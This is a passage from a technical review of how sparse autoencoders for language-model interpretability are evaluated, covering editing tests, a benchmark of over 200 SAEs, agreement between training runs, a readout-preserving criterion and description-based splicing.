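$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{the single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

Their reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three such directions, one per attribute. They then put this dictionary and several SAEs through the same tests:

- Splice the reconstructions into the attention heads and measure how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" survives.
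- Keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and check whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the error contains something the task needs.
- Change one attribute, for example from Mary to another name, by removing one latent and adding another. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same word as it does with the activation from a sentence that really contains the new name.

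ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on the first two tests, but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Gated SAEs came closer, and TopK SAEs closer still. Preserving the model's behaviour was not enough to make the latents useful for control, even within a single task. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests, so even if narrow tasks don't require good reconstruction everywhere, as the second position holds, a general SAE may still handle a given narrow task poorly.

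An SAE can pass an editing test without separating the attributes being edited. With about 100,000 latents, it could have one for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping one latent for another would then always succeed, but only by replacing the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues fixed an SAE's decoder at its random starting values and found that editing became significantly worse. In the main comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully random decoder also lowered the editing score, from 0.72 to 0.55, and only a decoder that could move partway from its starting values matched the trained one. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Korznikov and colleagues also used a more lenient test, in which they searched for the best set of latents to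 change and allowed any number of them, while Makelov and colleagues mostly allowed two.

### Loss and usefulness across 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues compared the measures on a much larger scale. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and gave each SAE eight scores. The last column shows how each score changes as L0 rises.

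| Score | What it tests | With more active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Predictions after splicing | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and predict when it is active | Often worse |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents identify a concept | Best at moderate L0 |
| Absorption | Whether a latent for a first letter misses some words | Better |
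| RAVEL | Whether edits change one fact and leave others alone | Better |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | Best at moderate L0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes intact | Better |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but keeps the rest | No clear trend reported |

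Several scores rise with both loss recovered and L0, the number of active latents. A score can therefore seem to depend on the loss when both the score and the loss depend on L0. A fair comparison has to hold L0 fixed.

At low L0, loss recovered separated the designs clearly. BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-annealing (a variant of the ReLU design), with the standard ReLU SAE last. ReLU's last place mostly agreed with the other tests, since every other design also beat it on absorption, correlation removal, RAVEL and perturbation. But Matryoshka SAEs, fifth by loss recovered, had the best scores on five of the eight measures, especially with 40 to 200 active latents. A researcher who picked the top design by loss recovered would therefore have chosen the wrong one for most of these purposes.

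Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and interpretability scores, but it worsened absorption. It also worsened correlation removal for most designs, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they removed. They suspect that a wider SAE splits one concept across many latents, so removing a few no longer removes the concept. Correlation removal improved with size only for Matryoshka SAEs. Their training also makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations on its own, which probably keeps some latents general.

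This is good evidence that a smaller loss gap can come with less useful latents, but the tests have weaknesses. They cover only concepts with labelled data, which are a tiny share of what a model represents. Matryoshka's advantage at removing correlations didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents the concepts poorly. All designs' probing scores fell within a narrow range. On several tasks, methods that don't use SAEs did better than any SAE, so an SAE that scores well against other SAEs isn't necessarily the best tool.

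Researchers still disagree about whether SAEs are useful enough in practice. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering a model, written in reply to one whose title claims the opposite.

### Agreement between training runs

If latents correspond to something in the model, two SAEs trained from different random starts should find similar ones. In the comments where the critic had asked for a smaller loss gap, a commenter suggested first showing that many SAEs trained on the same model agree, before raising the standard for spliced performance. The commenter's analogy was DNA sequencing, in which biologists run a sample many times and compare the results.

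Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how this agreement develops during training. For each latent in one SAE, Liu found the latent in the other with the most similar decoder direction, then averaged these similarities. Random dictionaries score above zero on this measure because each latent has many possible matches. In 128 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of 0.09, but the closest of 1,000 random directions to a given one has a similarity of about 0.29. Liu therefore divided each result by the score of random dictionaries.

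On a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on an arithmetic task, the SAEs' reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. Agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score. On Pythia-410M, agreement eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score, regardless of dictionary size. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would have produced SAEs that reconstructed activations well but used largely arbitrary directions.

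*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5 per cent of the random score. Longer training raises this similarity, but agreement on when latents are active and what they do takes longer to develop.

These results count against using reconstruction alone to decide when an SAE is finished. They don't apply equally to every SAE, since Braun and colleagues found similar directions across seeds in their local and downstream SAEs, though not in their end-to-end ones. Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Liu found that replacing inactive latents during training raised the agreement score to 0.888 by the tenth pass, but the score then fell below that of SAEs trained without replacement. Two SAEs can also agree perfectly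 on a misleading latent, for example if both merge "starts with S" into their latent for "snake".

### Keeping what a linear readout can recover

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes a criterion between squared error and the loss gap. The criterion is whether a linear readout fitted to the reconstructions makes the same predictions as one fitted to the true activations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's entries that predicts some quantity, such as whether a sentence is positive. The "decoders" in the title are these readouts, not the SAE's decoder.

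Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation in each of its $n$ rows. Ridge regression, which fits a linear readout while penalising large weights with strength $\lambda$, turns a list of target values $y$ into the predictions $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Training adds the squared difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$, averaged over random targets, to the usual squared error. The new term limits the influence of directions in which activations vary a lot. With $n\lambda = 1$, leaving out a direction with a total squared length of 9 raises the new term by 0.81, and leaving out one with a squared length of 99 raises it by 0.98. The second omission raises the squared error 11 times as much as the first.

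This term can't entirely replace squared error. If we swapped the first two entries of every activation, a newly fitted readout would have the matching weights swapped and make the same predictions, so the term would be zero. But the language model's later layers have fixed weights and would receive the wrong values in both places. Squared error keeps the reconstruction in the form those layers were trained on.

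Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active. Compared with squared error alone, the added term reduced the mismatch between readouts by about 11 per cent without making the squared error worse. It also reduced KL divergence on ordinary text by 1 to 2.6 per cent. But in all three pairs it lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on the task Makelov and colleagues had used, choosing between two names. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents also did very slightly worse with the added term.

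The differences are small, and the main experiment covers one layer of one model. Still, the same SAEs did better on one measure of what activations contain and on average KL divergence but worse on a specific task, so a researcher who cares about that task can't rely on either of the first two measures.

### Splicing in written descriptions

People understand a latent through a description, such as "words expressing kindness", which the usual splice doesn't test. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to test these descriptions too. A language model reads each latent's description and a passage of text, then estimates how active the latent should be. The SAE's decoder turns these estimates into an activation, which goes back into the original model. The resulting loss gap measures the quality of the descriptions a person would read.

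In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder in this way almost completely destroyed the model's performance. To find out why, the group studied an SAE for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active on a token. They first kept only some of the active latents, at their true values. Keeping the strongest 20 per cent gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. When they chose latents at random, they had to keep most of them to get a similar result.

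They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the descriptions and asked which latents were active on the last word of a passage. It identified 42 per cent of the active latents, and 58 per cent when it was also given a score for the quality of each description. If it missed some of the strongest latents, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats, even when it had found more than half of the total.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The model correctly rejected about 90 per cent of inactive latents, but the other 10 per cent amount to some 13,000 latents wrongly switched on, when only 50 should be active. Even if it rejected 99.9 per cent, about 130 would be wrongly switched on. Estimates of how strongly a latent was active were also poor, correlating with the true values at only 0.16 to 0.21.

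These errors add to the SAE's own, so an SAE with no loss gap would still leave most of this gap. Better descriptions or a better simulator might reduce it, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to the latents themselves. This gap is more relevant than the SAE's own for someone who wants to rewrite a layer in terms people can read. Someone who only needs to know whether one latent is active can get that from the SAE's encoder, and a description that fails on weak activations may be good enough.
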